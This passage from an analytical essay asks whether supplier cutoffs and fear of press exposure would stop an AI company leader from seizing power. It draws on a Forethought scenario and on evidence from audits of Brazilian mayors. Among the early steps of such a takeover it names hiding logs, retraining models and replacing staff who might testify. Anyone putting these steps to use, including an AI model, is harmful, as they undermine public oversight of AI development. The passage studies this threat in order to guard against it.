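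These dependencies exist in 2026, and they are the best reason to doubt that any AI company's leader could soon ignore a determined government. The leader in Forethought's scenario escapes them only by first building an industrial empire.

But suppliers have little reason to cut the company off on their own. A chip company would lose a large customer, and a power company has a contract to fulfil. Customers who have built their business on a model may not be able to switch quickly. Someone in authority would have to order the cutoff, or enough of these companies would have to decide that the scandal will cost them more than cutting ties. Even then, the chips the company already owns would keep working.

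### Would fear of exposure come early enough?

Exposure might protect people without removing any leaders, if leaders behave well because they expect to be caught. Brazilian mayors stole less after auditors visited, and they had far less to lose than the head of a leading AI company. Forethought makes a related argument about coups. It suspects that many leaders would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent many attempts.

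This is encouraging because an AI executive will still need other people for a long time. She cannot hide logs, replace engineers and retrain models without somebody noticing the first steps, and anyone who notices could talk to a reporter. She may never begin if she expects a story at that stage to end her career.

Fear could also have the opposite effect on someone who has already done something serious. An AI executive might hope to make herself immune to prosecution by working faster, which the mayors could not do. If she expected reporters to publish in a few months and any investigation to take another eighteen, she would have a reason to spend that time replacing the employees most likely to testify against her.
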